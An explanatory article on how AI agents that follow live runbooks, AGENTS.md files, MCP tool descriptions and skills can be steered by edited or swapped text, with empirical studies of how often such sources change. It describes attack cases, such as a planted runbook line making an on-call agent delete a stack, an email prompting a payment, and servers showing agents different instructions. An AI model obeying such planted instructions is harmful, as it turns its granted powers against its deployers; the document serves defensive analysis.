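# Runtime content control in AI agents that fetch external instructions

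## What does it mean for an AI agent to take instructions from an outside source?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions such as running a command or sending a message. Before acting, many agents open a runbook (a written procedure for dealing with a known fault), a vendor's documentation page or a downloaded folder of instructions, and carry out the steps there. The agent's builder usually chooses such a source once, but the text there can differ every time the agent runs. Runtime content control is the ability to determine, at each execution, which outside text may influence what the agent does.

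Without tools, a model can only produce text, so a person has to act on it. Granados (2026), writing for the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, recalls that arrangement, in which the model lists the steps and the person opens the calendar, creates the ticket or runs the pipeline. In an agent, a program that developers call a harness does this work instead. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes it as a loop. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions it permits, returns the results and repeats until the work is done. Joshi's own harness stops after about 100 rounds. The model never contacts a server itself; its reply only requests actions, and the harness's permission rules determine whether they are carried out.

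### One run of an on-call agent

Srivastava (2026), in *Your Agent Trusts That Wiki. Should It?*, tells of a team building an agent for on-call work, the duty of responding when a system fails, often in the middle of the night. The agent would read the relevant runbook on the company's internal wiki, assess the situation and apply the remedy, so that no engineer had to wake up at 3 a.m. and work through a checklist. It therefore needed real power. It could restart services, scale resources and in some cases delete and recreate whole stacks (a stack is the group of servers, databases and network settings that together make up one running system). A single run might go like this:

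1. Trigger: a monitoring system raises an alert because a service is short of memory. In other agents a person's request or a timetable starts the run.
2. Fetch: the agent requests the runbook page and receives its live content, meaning whatever the page holds at that moment.
3. Context: the harness places the text in the model's context, the body of text from which the model produces its next reply. The builder's standing instructions and the details of the alert are already there.
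4. Plan: the model matches the alert against the runbook and works out what to do.
5. Tool call: the model writes a structured request, for instance to restart a named service, and the harness runs it if the permission rules allow.
6. Effect: the service restarts. The harness adds the result to the context, and the model either plans another step or ends the run.

Some of these effects last. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, warns that a tool call can have consequences that are difficult or impossible to reverse and asks for extra care in such cases.

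While Srivastava's team was designing the agent, a security reviewer asked what would happen if someone modified the wiki page. Srivastava reports no actual attack, but suppose someone added a one-line instruction to delete and recreate the affected stack once memory pressure passes a threshold. All six steps would run as before. The alert is genuine, the agent fetches the right page, and it has permission to delete a stack. The new line also looks ordinary, since legitimate runbooks contain steps like it. Srivastava concludes that the agent was "doing exactly what it was configured to do". The builder had agreed to trust the wiki, but Srivastava considers this different from agreeing to every future version of it.

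A colleague could add the same line in good faith, expecting a human engineer to check first whether the stack held the only copy of something important. The agent may skip this check unless the runbook includes it.

### The people and organisations involved

The builder designs and configures the agent and picks its sources. OpenAI's documents use "developer" for roughly this role. The deployer runs the agent for its own purposes. In the runbook case, the builder and deployer belong to the same company. A user is a person who makes a request of the agent or relies on its work. At 3 a.m. there may be no user present. Joshi calls this an unwatched turn, meaning that no person is there to answer any question that comes up.

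The source publisher is anyone who can edit what the agent reads. On a company wiki, that may be most of the staff, many of whom will not know that an agent acts on their pages. The model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and shapes how it ranks competing instructions, but does not help write the runbook. If the team had downloaded its procedure as a ready-made package, the package would have passed from its author to the deployer through a marketplace.

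An attacker wants the agent to act against the interests of the people it works for. The runbook attack requires only permission to edit one page, or the stolen password of someone with that permission. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, the harness or the servers.

### Where the instructions come from

An internal wiki is the simplest kind of instruction source. Employees with editing rights can change it, and the agent reads it when a task requires it. Srivastava points out that companies review and approve changes to code, while most wikis publish changes to text without either step. Vendor documentation works the same way for the agent, but people at another firm edit it. An attacker has to compromise the vendor's site to alter it, but needs no access to the deployer's company. The deployer is also less likely to notice the change, because vendors revise their pages routinely.

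Coding agents often find their instructions in the project they are working on. AGENTS.md is a plain text file that developers keep beside their code. According to Kearns (2026), in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, it can describe where the relevant code lives, which commands to run, which files need special handling, and what must be true before a change counts as complete. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the format, according to its website, AGENTS.md. The agent automatically reads the file nearest to the code it is editing and attempts to run the test commands listed there, although an explicit request from the user takes precedence. Anyone who can get a change accepted into the project can edit the file, which may be many people in a project with many contributors. Anyone who downloads the project also gets the file.

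The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard for communication between AI agents and outside services. A program called an MCP server offers tools to the agent, each with a description, written by the server's operator, that the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, allows the set of tools to change and provides for a notice to connected agents when it does. Each list of tools also carries a freshness time, which is five minutes in the specification's example. The MCP library for Python stores a list and reuses it until that time runs out. In a feature request headed *MCP*, however, a user of Cursor's command-line program reported that the program ignored change notices and picked up new tools only after a restart. Two agents connected to the same server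 can therefore be working from different descriptions at the same time.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Anthropic launched the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* describes how an agent reads a skill in stages. At startup, the agent loads only the skill's name and a short description into its context, which takes about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a request matches the description, the agent reads the main instruction file. It opens further files only if those instructions refer to them. The agent runs scripts and receives their output without reading the code.

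A skill's author can edit it, and so can anyone who takes over the author's account. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that community marketplaces list hundreds of thousands of skills and that the major ones do not require a security review. An installed skill is a copy on the deployer's own disk, but its instructions can send the agent to a web address whose content can change at any time. Snyk's *claude-api* (2026), a security audit of a skill with that name, flagged the skill for directing the agent to fetch current documentation from a list of live sources. Anthropic warns that even trustworthy skills can become unsafe when the outside material they depend on changes. The exposure depends on the product. Skills that run through Anthropic's API have no network access, whereas those in Claude Code, its coding agent, have the same network access as any other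 program on the user's computer.

The last kind of source is the shared prompt library, a collection of saved prompts that a team or supplier keeps in one place. Unlike with the other kinds, the user decides when the agent reads a prompt, typically by typing its name. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, sorts the mechanisms of Claude Code by who makes that decision. The surrounding software always loads a project instruction file, the model selects a skill or tool, and the user calls up a saved prompt. But the user chooses only the prompt's name, and the library's maintainers may have changed its wording since the user last called it up. MCP servers can supply prompts as well as tools, and the latest revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires a freshness time on lists of prompts too.

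### Why builders leave the source live

Srivastava's team could have copied the runbook into the agent's configuration, but the copy would go out of date as the infrastructure changed. If someone renames a service or moves a database and updates the wiki, an agent with last quarter's copy can restart the wrong thing. Reading the live page is the obvious way to avoid this. The AGENTS.md website advises developers to treat the file as "living documentation".

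Live sources also save the builder work. The on-call team already maintains its runbooks for human readers, so one edit serves both the engineers and the agent. A vendor knows about changes to its product before its customers do, and it pays people to document them. A builder who keeps copies of those pages instead has to watch the originals for changes, for every vendor the agent deals with.

The history of these formats fits this pattern, with builders gaining flexibility at each stage and giving up some control over what could reach the model. Li and colleagues begin with ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI launched in 2023. A plugin had to declare its permitted operations in a technical format and pass a review before publication. Few developers or users adopted plugins, which Li and colleagues attribute to the programming skill required and to plugins' inability to express procedures with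 many steps. OpenAI closed the scheme in April 2024. MCP dropped the mandatory review. Skills dropped the need to program, so anyone who can write instructions in plain language can make one, and several dozen agent products now accept them.

### How this differs from indirect prompt injection

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material an agent reads while doing another task. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the page contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's private files. If the agent obeys, it has treated information as a command, which most people would call a malfunction.

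Model developers try to prevent this by ranking the text in the context according to its source. OpenAI's scheme ranks the company's own rules first, then developers' instructions, then users' instructions. Tool outputs, including fetched web pages, have no authority, and the model should ignore any instructions in them "unless an applicable higher-level instruction delegates authority to it".

The runbook agent falls under that exception. Its wiki page arrives as a tool output and would ordinarily rank last, but the builder has told the agent to follow the runbook, which gives the page the authority of an instruction. The line that someone added yesterday gains the same authority, so even a model with perfect resistance to indirect prompt injection could still delete the stack. If the agent ignored the page, it would be useless for the job. The page's authority depends on the builder's instruction,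 not on the kind of page, so a vendor document that is only information to an agent summarising it becomes a set of orders when an agent has to carry out its steps.

A careful model might still refuse, because OpenAI's rules also tell it to disregard an instruction that conflicts with the evident intent of a higher-ranking one or that looks like a mistake. That should help against crude edits, such as an order to wipe every database in response to a minor alert. It should help much less against Srivastava's line, which describes a routine operation that the builder deliberately gave the agent the power to perform. The model also cannot tell that the line is new unless someone has supplied the earlier text for comparison.

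Writers disagree about what counts as prompt injection. Snyk classifies fetching live documentation as indirect prompt injection, and Srivastava calls the wiki problem prompt injection at the end of his article. Li and colleagues distinguish conventional indirect injection from attacks through skills, because a skill file consists entirely of instructions. They compare it with databases, where programmers stop a similar attack by sending the command and the user's data through separate channels, so that the data can never run as a command. Skills and runbooks have no second channel. The distinction is worth keeping because the two problems call for different checks. Against indirect prompt injection, the defender has to stop the agent from treating data as instructions. A runbook is meant to be instructions, so the defender has to check whether the people responsible for the agent authorised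 this version.

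## Why is consent to a source not control over what it says?

In Srivastava's example, a team configures an agent to use a runbook on a wiki page, and the agent fetches the page later, on the night of an alert. Approving the page as an instruction source permits the agent to fetch it. Approving the text that was there on the day of configuration permits the agent to follow that text. Neither approval by itself covers the text the page returns on the night of the alert. If nobody has edited the page, the text is the same and no problem arises, but the agent can't tell this from the address.

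Consent determines which texts the builder has agreed the agent may follow. Control is the ability to ensure that the agent acts on the text it fetches only if that text is one of them. A builder can have consented to very few texts, perhaps one page that the team read line by line, and still run an agent that follows whatever it finds at the source. That agent behaves as though the builder had approved every possible text.

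### Four things a builder may have agreed to

The builder could have meant at least four different things by putting the page's address in a configuration file, so the file does not settle how large C is. The table compares these meanings for two edits to the runbook. In one, a colleague corrects the name of a service after a migration. In the other, someone adds the line that tells the agent to delete and recreate the affected stack.

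| The builder agreed to | Corrected service name | New line to delete the stack |
|---|---|---|
| One version, x(t0) | Outside the agreement until someone approves the new text | Outside the agreement |
| Any version within stated limits | Inside, if the limits allow names to change | Outside, if the limits exclude deletion |
| Any version that a named publisher signs | Inside, once the publisher signs it | Inside only if the publisher signs it |
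| Anything the address returns | Inside | Inside |

An agreement with limits might let the runbook tell the agent to restart or scale services and nothing else. Such limits work only if someone writes them in a form that software can check and the software does check them. Li and colleagues point out, for example, that a skill's author can list the tools the skill may use, but the specification does not require anyone to enforce the list. Claude Code applies the list when authorising tool use, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it.

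Limits on the type of action also miss changes of degree. Srivastava describes an attacker who adjusts a threshold in the runbook so that the agent takes increasingly drastic steps under increasingly common conditions. If the builder allowed deletion above 95% memory use and the runbook now sets the threshold at 60%, the action is still deletion, so the limit doesn't block it.

A publisher's signature is a value computed from the text with a secret key, which anyone can verify with the matching public key. It shows who approved the text, but a publisher can sign a mistake. An old runbook's signature also stays valid, so if an outdated version could do harm, the builder has to require the latest signed version.

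A builder who adds no check has in practice agreed to anything the address returns. Li and colleagues find the same default in skills, and use the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what the user approves and what the skill may then do. The user approves a description and perhaps reads the instructions as they stand that day. The approval then lasts through all later sessions and covers every action the skill may direct, however serious. It also still applies when the content changes, because it is tied to the skill's identity and not to a version. It therefore covers edits anyone makes after installation, including someone who has stolen the author's password.

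### What control consists of

Control can be broken into four abilities: to see the text before it takes effect, to refuse it, to limit what it can cause, and to reverse the result. A builder can have any of these without the others.

To see the text, a person or a program must examine x(t1) and compare it with x(t0) between the fetch and the first action. Nobody on the on-call team is doing this at 3 a.m. A log of the fetched page will help whoever investigates in the morning, but the stack is gone by then.

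Refusing a page requires a point at which the run can stop. A program can reject a page because it differs from the approved copy, without anyone having read the text. The service is still short of memory after a refusal, so the team also needs a fallback, such as waking an engineer or using the last approved runbook. A team without one may well switch the check off after a few bad nights.

Limits on what an agent can do work even if nobody knows what the text contains. If the agent's credentials let it restart services but not delete stacks, the added line can't make it delete one, whoever wrote the line. In Srivastava's case, though, some incidents call for deletion.

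How much can be undone depends on the action. A needless restart causes a short interruption. The team can rebuild a deleted stack's servers and network settings from configuration files, but it can't recover data that existed nowhere else. A payment or a message to customers may be impossible to take back.

Adding a source to the configuration gives the builder none of these abilities. The people who can edit the page determine x(t1), and approving the page gives the builder no say over what they write.

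### Time-of-check to time-of-use

Security engineers call the gap between t0 and t1 "time-of-check to time-of-use". A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program relies on the old check. For example, a program confirms that a file is harmless, someone swaps the file, and the program opens the replacement.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examines cases where an agent validates some outside state, such as a file or a reply from a service, and the state changes before the agent uses it. Lilienthal and Hong wrote 66 realistic user tasks to test for this flaw and combined three countermeasures: rewriting the prompt, monitoring the state for changes, and merging separate tool calls. With all three in place, the rate of such vulnerabilities in the agents' runs fell from 12% to 8%.

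Those changes happen while the agent is working on a task. In the runbook case, any check took place when the team set the agent up, possibly months earlier, and merging tool calls can't close a gap of that kind. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, draws on 39 papers to identify a recurring defect that connects the short gaps with the long ones: "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". It appears when an agent keeps a permission after the subtask that needed it has ended, when a browser agent plans its clicks on a page that then changes, and when an MCP client examines a tool's description when it first discovers the tool, then trusts the tool on every later call.

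The grouping is Rashidi's interpretation of other people's work, and no new experiment supports it. It does have a practical use, because the papers in Rashidi's collection on changing files and web pages and those on MCP attacks never cite each other, although a fresh check immediately before use is a candidate defence for both.

For many live sources, the term "time-of-check" overstates how much was checked. A builder who approves a whole wiki has probably not read most of its pages, and nobody ever checked x(t0) for the unread ones.

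### The confused deputy

Time-of-check to time-of-use explains how the wrong text gets in, but not why a person who can only edit a wiki ends up able to delete servers. That second problem is usually called the confused deputy, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that collected statistics on how people used it. To let it save them, the company gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

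Hardy finds it surprisingly hard to say who was to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission. In Hardy's analysis, the underlying problem is that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that had licensed it, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file. A user without a token for the billing file couldn't direct the compiler to it.

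Srivastava calls the wiki attack the confused deputy problem applied to instruction sources. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the general case: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." In the wiki attack, the agent received its power over the infrastructure legitimately, and the attacker redirects that power by editing a page.

Agents make the problem harder than it was at Tymshare. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives three reasons. A language model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the text in front of it. Authority passes through several people, programs and services. And the hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's reply, whereas the compiler received an explicit file name. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment.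 The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was limited to reading. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The bank can confirm who is calling, but it can't tell that a sentence in an email prompted the call.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack more narrowly, as one in which the agent uses its own permissions to reach something that the user giving the command is not allowed to access. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that does have access for everyone's salary. A check built on this definition compares the user's permissions with the agent's. It would not flag the runbook case, because the on-call team is allowed to delete stacks. The person who edited the page may lack that permission, but the check doesn't cover them because they never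 gave the agent a command. For live instruction sources, the check therefore has to include the source publisher's permissions too.

Hardy's remedy only partly solves this problem. An agent could in principle follow each line of a runbook with no more authority than the line's author has, so an edit by someone in marketing could not delete a stack. Ordinary wikis are not set up for this. Even if they were, the check would pass a line that an engineer with full permissions added in good faith, or that an attacker added from the engineer's account. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that checks permissions but ignores content and quantity can't prevent a data leak to a destination that the agent is allowed to use and that outsiders can observe. The proof does not cover deletion, but the difficulty is similar, because permission to perform an action doesn't establish whether this text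 should have triggered it.

### The authorization-transfer gap

So far x(t) has been a single page. Real instruction sources refer to other components, and each of those can change separately. In *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe the resulting problem as the authorization-transfer gap, in which an approval granted for one set of components ends up authorising another.

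Their example is a skill that pays invoices. A user authorises version 1.3 to make one payment to one vendor. The skill relies on version 2.1 of a helper skill for bank transfers, version 4.0 of a software package, and a particular version of the bank's payment service. Nobody changes the skill's folder, and its signature remains valid. But the skill does not fix the version of its helper, which is updated to 2.2. The new helper contacts an analytics service and changes the recipient before submitting the payment. A check of the skill's folder would find no changes, even though the money goes to the wrong account.

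Zhu and Wang add a variation in which no component changes. The user approves a payment by one route, but the agent makes it through a command-line program instead. The system's rules do not classify running that program as a payment, so a limit on payments never applies.

Approval therefore needs to cover the skill and everything it draws on, directly or through other components, which Zhu and Wang call its closure. Zhu and Wang examined 549 public skills from collections maintained by Anthropic and OpenAI. Of these, 526 came with additional files, but only 21 of those 526 listed every such file in the main instructions. Links in 67 of the skills led outside the skill's own folder. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that an unlisted file may be harmless or never used, but a builder who reads only the main instructions has often not seen everything the agent might load.

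They propose a principle called version non-inheritance, which means that a changed closure does not inherit the approval of the old one. They prove that ClosureBound, a monitor that rechecks the closure just before an action takes effect, has this property. An approval records a fingerprint of the exact closure, and the monitor permits the action only if the fingerprint taken at the moment of action matches. If any component that matters has changed, the two will almost certainly differ, so even a harmless update needs a new approval. The monitor also refuses the action if it can't establish what the closure now contains.

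The proof depends on conditions that live sources often fail to meet. The monitor must know every component that can affect the action and have current version information from an authoritative source, and the final check and the action must happen as one step. Zhu and Wang say the uncovered cases include harmful behaviour already present at approval and changes inside an outside service that presents the same version evidence as before, since "A stable URL does not prove an unchanged backend." They add that an MCP server's freshness time cannot fill the gap because it does not extend an old approval to a new version. They tested the program only on 40 synthetic cases that they wrote alongside it, and they have not released it, so the work is better evidence for how to state the problem than for how well the monitor would perform in a company.

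### Does trusting a source include trusting its updates?

Many people would deny that each new version needs its own approval. Someone who turns on automatic software updates agrees to updates that nobody has written yet. A patient wants a doctor who follows current guidelines, not the ones in force when the doctor qualified. Similarly, a team that points its agent at the wiki wants the agent to use the current runbook.

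This is often correct as a claim about consent. People can sensibly agree in advance to texts they have not seen if they know who the publisher is, the publisher's editorial process catches most errors before release, and a bad version can do only limited damage. Clinical guidelines usually meet these conditions. A named body issues them after expert review, and a doctor applies them to one patient at a time and can depart from them when they don't fit.

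An open wiki is a risky source for an agent that can delete stacks, because anyone with an account can publish, most edits go live without review, and one line can destroy a running system. Vendor documentation is a mixed case because the publisher is known and probably employs editors, but those editors write for engineers who will think before typing a command, so an honest mistake can be enough to cause damage even without an attacker.

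The three conditions are not equally reliable. A stolen password can defeat the first two unnoticed, since the page still appears under the publisher's name, but limits on the agent's permissions still work. A builder who can't verify a publisher's editing process can still reasonably let an agent follow restart instructions from live pages if a needless restart does little harm.

The software analogy also supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. Well-designed update systems on phones and computers verify the publisher's signature on each update and reject a file without one, rather than installing whatever a web address returns. Owners have agreed to any version that a named publisher signs, and the device enforces that agreement every time. An agent that reads a live page usually has no such check, so the builder would have to add one for the analogy to fit.

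A person can sensibly consent to future updates without controlling what they contain. A phone's owner has no influence over next month's update, will probably never read it, and relies on the publisher's competence and the device's checks. An agent's builder can choose the same position, but should know that the publisher then controls the content.

### How the law adopts texts that change

Lawmakers must choose between a fixed version and future revisions whenever a rule adopts a text that someone else maintains. For example, a fire regulation can require compliance with the 2018 edition of a technical standard, or with the standard "as amended". Under the second wording, the organisation that revises the standard also changes what the regulation requires. Legal scholars call this dynamic incorporation.

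Under section 51.1(f) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), US federal agencies incorporate only the approved edition of a publication, and "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included." The copy of the section in FindLaw's *§ 1.51.1 Policy*, last updated in January 2025, has the same wording. Under the surrounding sections, an agency must state the publication's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, and place a copy on file with the Office of the Federal Register. To adopt a revision, it must publish a notice of the change, amend the Code, file the revised text and notify the Director of the Federal Register in writing.

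In the notation above, the agency approves x(t0), keeps a copy of it, and requires a new approval for x(t1). This causes delays, so a company may have to comply with an edition that the standard's publisher has already replaced.

Congress, however, has sometimes agreed in advance to rules that others can later change. The Lacey Act of 1900 makes it a federal offence to import animals or plants in violation of a foreign nation's law. Larkin (2015), in *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, observes that the statute in effect adopts whatever foreign nations enact on taking wildlife and plants. This is a legal counterpart of agreeing to anything an address returns. An importer who buys timber through several intermediaries can commit a crime in the United States because another country changed its rules. Larkin, a legal fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues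 that this is unconstitutional, partly because criminal law should be fixed and precise. His article is advocacy, and federal prosecutors have still brought cases under the Act.

Dorf (2008), in *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, is more sympathetic to the practice. Adopting another jurisdiction's law as it changes reduces the work of lawmaking, can produce better rules, and helps jurisdictions solve problems that none can solve alone. It also hands over lawmaking power, and in Dorf's view, the harder it is for the legislature to take that power back, the closer the arrangement comes to giving up sovereignty.

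By that test, the agent's builder is in a strong position, since removing an address from a configuration file takes a minute. But withdrawal only helps with later runs, and only after someone has noticed the change. When a foreign government amends its wildlife law, prosecutors and judges can question how the new text applies before anyone is punished. An agent that reads a live runbook can act on an edit minutes after someone saves it, without anyone else reviewing it first.

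## How often does the content of trusted sources change?

If a source almost never changed, approving it once would be nearly the same as approving its text. Researchers have measured change mainly in MCP servers and skills, because anyone can download a public registry or marketplace and compare its entries. Company wikis are closed to outsiders, so these measurements don't directly apply to the runbook agent. A team can usually measure change in its own wiki by counting last year's edits in the page history.

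### What changed between versions of MCP servers

The public MCP registry lets a program look up a server by name and find where to download or reach it. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) copied the whole registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers, and 8,900 of them had published more than one version since September 2025, the date of the earliest entry. Kraishan compared each version with the next, giving 37,160 pairs, and sorted the changes into three types. One server can appear in several rows.

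| Type of change | What happened | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The server offered a new package or address alongside the old ones | 21.0% |
| Breaking | The server withdrew a package or address | 15.7% |
| Silent semantic | The names stayed the same, but the description or destination changed | 40.6% |

In total, 51.1% of the servers changed in at least one of these ways. A change is "silent" if the entry kept its identifiers, so a program that checks only those would miss the change. The version number still differed, because every comparison was between two versions. For about nine in ten servers in the silent group, the description changed at some point. A corrected spelling mistake counts the same as a new purpose, so the 40.6% figure is a poor guide to how many servers changed in a way that would matter to an agent.

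A smaller, more worrying group of 370 servers (4.2%) kept their names but moved their remote addresses to different hosts. An agent that already used one of these servers could end up sending its requests to another machine, perhaps with another owner, and the protocol gives no notice of the move. Kraishan believes most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the agent can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

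Of the servers that changed at all, half changed on the day they first appeared, and three quarters changed within a week. Their authors were probably correcting mistakes they noticed in new entries. A builder who reviewed one of these servers on its release day may have approved a version that its author replaced later that day.

The census has a large gap because the registry does not version tool definitions. Each of its 72,606 version records stores a short description of the server, the packages to install and the addresses to contact, but not the names, descriptions or inputs of individual tools. An agent gets those from the server when it connects. Suppose a server's operator rewrites the description of an invoice lookup tool so that the model also sends the customer's bank details. The model would read the new description at the next connection, but the registry entry would not change.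 Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool definitions from the servers' source code, but only as they stood in August 2026, with no earlier copies for comparison.

The headline rate can therefore be too high, because it includes trivial edits to descriptions, or too low, because it misses changes to the tools themselves. It also leaves out the 12,743 servers with a single version. Including them lowers the share with a recorded change to 21%, although some of them may have changed while keeping the same address. Most of the servers are also obscure. The median server's code had one star on GitHub, where developers publish and bookmark projects, so the results may not apply to the few servers that large companies use.

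### Tools that changed while the version stayed the same

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, measured what tools returned, which a registry can't show. They fixed the versions of 16 published MCP servers with 59 tools, recorded the tools' responses to a set of test inputs, and then repeated the test eleven times over eleven weeks. Before comparing responses, they removed details that differ on every call, such as timestamps and request numbers. Seven of the 59 tools (about 12%) returned responses that differed from the recorded ones, even though the server version had not changed.

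Because the version was fixed, the cause can't be a new release in the registry, which leaves the software around the server and the outside service it calls. Three of the seven tools changed after the researchers reinstalled the server at the same version. Installation often downloads other packages the server needs, and one of those may have been newer. For the other four, the outside service is the more likely cause. Many MCP servers mainly pass requests to such a service, and its operator can change it without changing the server. These are inferences, because a different answer shows only that something changed. In some cases only the data may have changed, as when a tool that looks up prices returns today's price.

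The sample of 59 tools is small. If it were random, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 23%, but tools on the same server probably change together, so the real uncertainty is wider. The test also misses any change that its inputs don't trigger or that doesn't affect the answer. For example, a tool that began copying users' messages to a stranger while answering as before would pass. Chen and colleagues use the same comparison to check a tool before an agent relies on it, and their check has the same limit.

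Even so, seven tools are enough to show that a fixed version number does not guarantee fixed behaviour. An agent's builder can keep the server's own code unchanged and still get a different answer in November than in September.

### How much of a skill lies outside its folder

An installed skill is a copy that usually stays the same until someone updates it. The security vendor Noma contrasts this with MCP servers set to use the latest version, which fetch any new release every time the agent loads them (Help Net Security, *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, 2026).

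The stable copy is less reassuring if its instructions send the agent to content elsewhere. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, used Snyk's scanner to look for such instructions in 3,984 skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, wrote a program that extracts a skill's dependencies and ran it on 1.43 million skills. PromptArmor, another security vendor, analysed 1,046,413 skills. The reported shares of skills range from 3% to 52%, largely because the studies counted different things.

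| Who counted | What they counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Loads code or instructions from outside while running | 2.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Fetches content that third parties write | 17.7% |
| Jia and colleagues | Depends on an outside service | 22.3% |
| PromptArmor | Includes an outside package or web address | 52.1% |

The 2.9% comes closest to the runbook's sense of an instruction source. One example is the skill for Moltbook, a website for AI agents. Every few hours, it runs without supervision, checks whether the site has published a new version of the skill, and replaces its own instructions if so. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues put the site's user base at 1.5 million users and point out that its operator could redirect them all by editing one file. The 17.7% also covers skills that only read web pages or forum posts as information,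 where the danger is indirect prompt injection. The 52.1% is broader still, since it can include outside packages fixed to one version and web links that no agent ever opens.

When one skill reuses another, it also takes on that skill's packages, which a direct count misses. Jia and colleagues found that about 72% of the packages from npm and 73% of those from PyPI, the main public collections for JavaScript and Python, entered through a reused skill. A reviewer who reads only the skill being installed would miss most of them. The program that produced these numbers scored 0.95 on hand-labelled examples, where 1 means no missed and no false dependencies.

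In their audit of 549 skills from Anthropic and OpenAI, Zhu and Wang found none with a field listing its dependencies, which the format does not require. The audit provides limited evidence about live sources. Although 67 skills had links out of their own folders, all 208 of those links led to files elsewhere in the same collection rather than to outside websites. The audit also checked only whether the main instructions contained each file's full path, so it could not show which files an agent would load.

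Jia and colleagues cite a complaint from Claude Code users that skills circulate as copies with no record of the original's location or version. Neither harmful edits nor corrections to the original reach these copies, and their owners can't easily tell when the two have diverged. Searching for the original by name may not help, since 59% of skills share their name with another.

### How the text comes to change

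Most changes are ordinary editing. A service gets a new name, a vendor releases a new product version, or someone rewrites a confusing paragraph. Publishers also make mistakes while editing, such as pasting the live database's address into instructions for a test system. An agent will act on the mistake as readily as on the correct text, and the page history will show a normal edit by one of the usual authors.

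An attacker with a stolen password leaves much the same trace, and an employee with a grievance may not need to steal one. A publisher may also plan the switch from the start. The Hacker News (2026) reported a test in which the security company AIR published a skill that linked to a web page, then replaced the page after people had installed the skill.

Sometimes the text changes because the source has a new owner. If an organisation stops paying for its domain name, whoever registers it next controls every page there that old skills and runbooks still link to. Kraishan found 2,548 servers in the MCP registry whose listed code repository no longer existed at the stated address. This shows how many outdated references had been left in place, although a missing repository is different from a lapsed domain, and nobody had necessarily taken over the old addresses. The sale of a project is harder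 to notice because nothing breaks. The buyer gets the name, the address and the existing users, and can publish the next update to all of them. If the builder approved the source because of the seller's reputation, that approval now covers a buyer the builder has never assessed.

Finally, a server can return different text to different readers. Websites do this for good reasons, such as showing a page in the visitor's language. But a server can also show a harmless page to a person's browser and other instructions to a program that identifies itself as an agent. Nobody has to edit anything between the review and the run, and a reviewer who reopens the page will still see the harmless version. A researcher's census could also miss the other instructions, because it records only what the server returns to the researcher.

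### Twelve sources over ten weeks

Even a low rate of change adds up when an agent reads several sources. In an invented example, an agent uses 12 sources, and each has a 2% chance of changing in any given week. The chance that all 12 stay the same for a week is 0.98 to the power of 12, or about 78.5%, so the chance that at least one changes is about 21.5%. Over ten weeks, the chance that nothing changes is 0.98 to the power of 120, or about 9%, so the chance of at least one change is about 91%.

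The result from Chen and colleagues suggests that 2% is not wildly high. They found seven changes among 59 tools in eleven weeks, which is about 1.1% per tool per week if the rate was steady. With twelve such tools, the chance of at least one change would be 13% in one week and about 75% over ten weeks.

These calculations assume that the sources change independently of one another and that one week does not affect the next. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. If all 12 sources are pages on one vendor's site, the vendor may revise them together with each product release. If they always change at once, the chance of any change is only 2% in a week and about 18% over ten weeks, but each change affects all 12 pages. The expected number of page changes over the ten weeks is still 2.4. A steady weekly rate is also doubtful, because many MCP servers first changed within days of publication.

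The arithmetic doesn't measure how many changes are harmful. At the same invented rate, a company whose agents read 1,000 sources would see about 1,040 changes a year. If one change in a thousand were an attack, also an invented figure, an alarm for every change would sound about a thousand times for each attack, and the people answering it would soon stop reading closely.

Evidence from the MCP registry also suggests that change alone is a weak sign of attack. Silent changes were common across the registry, but Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for tool descriptions with hidden instructions like those in published attacks and found none. The search used pattern matching, so it would have missed instructions in disguised wording.

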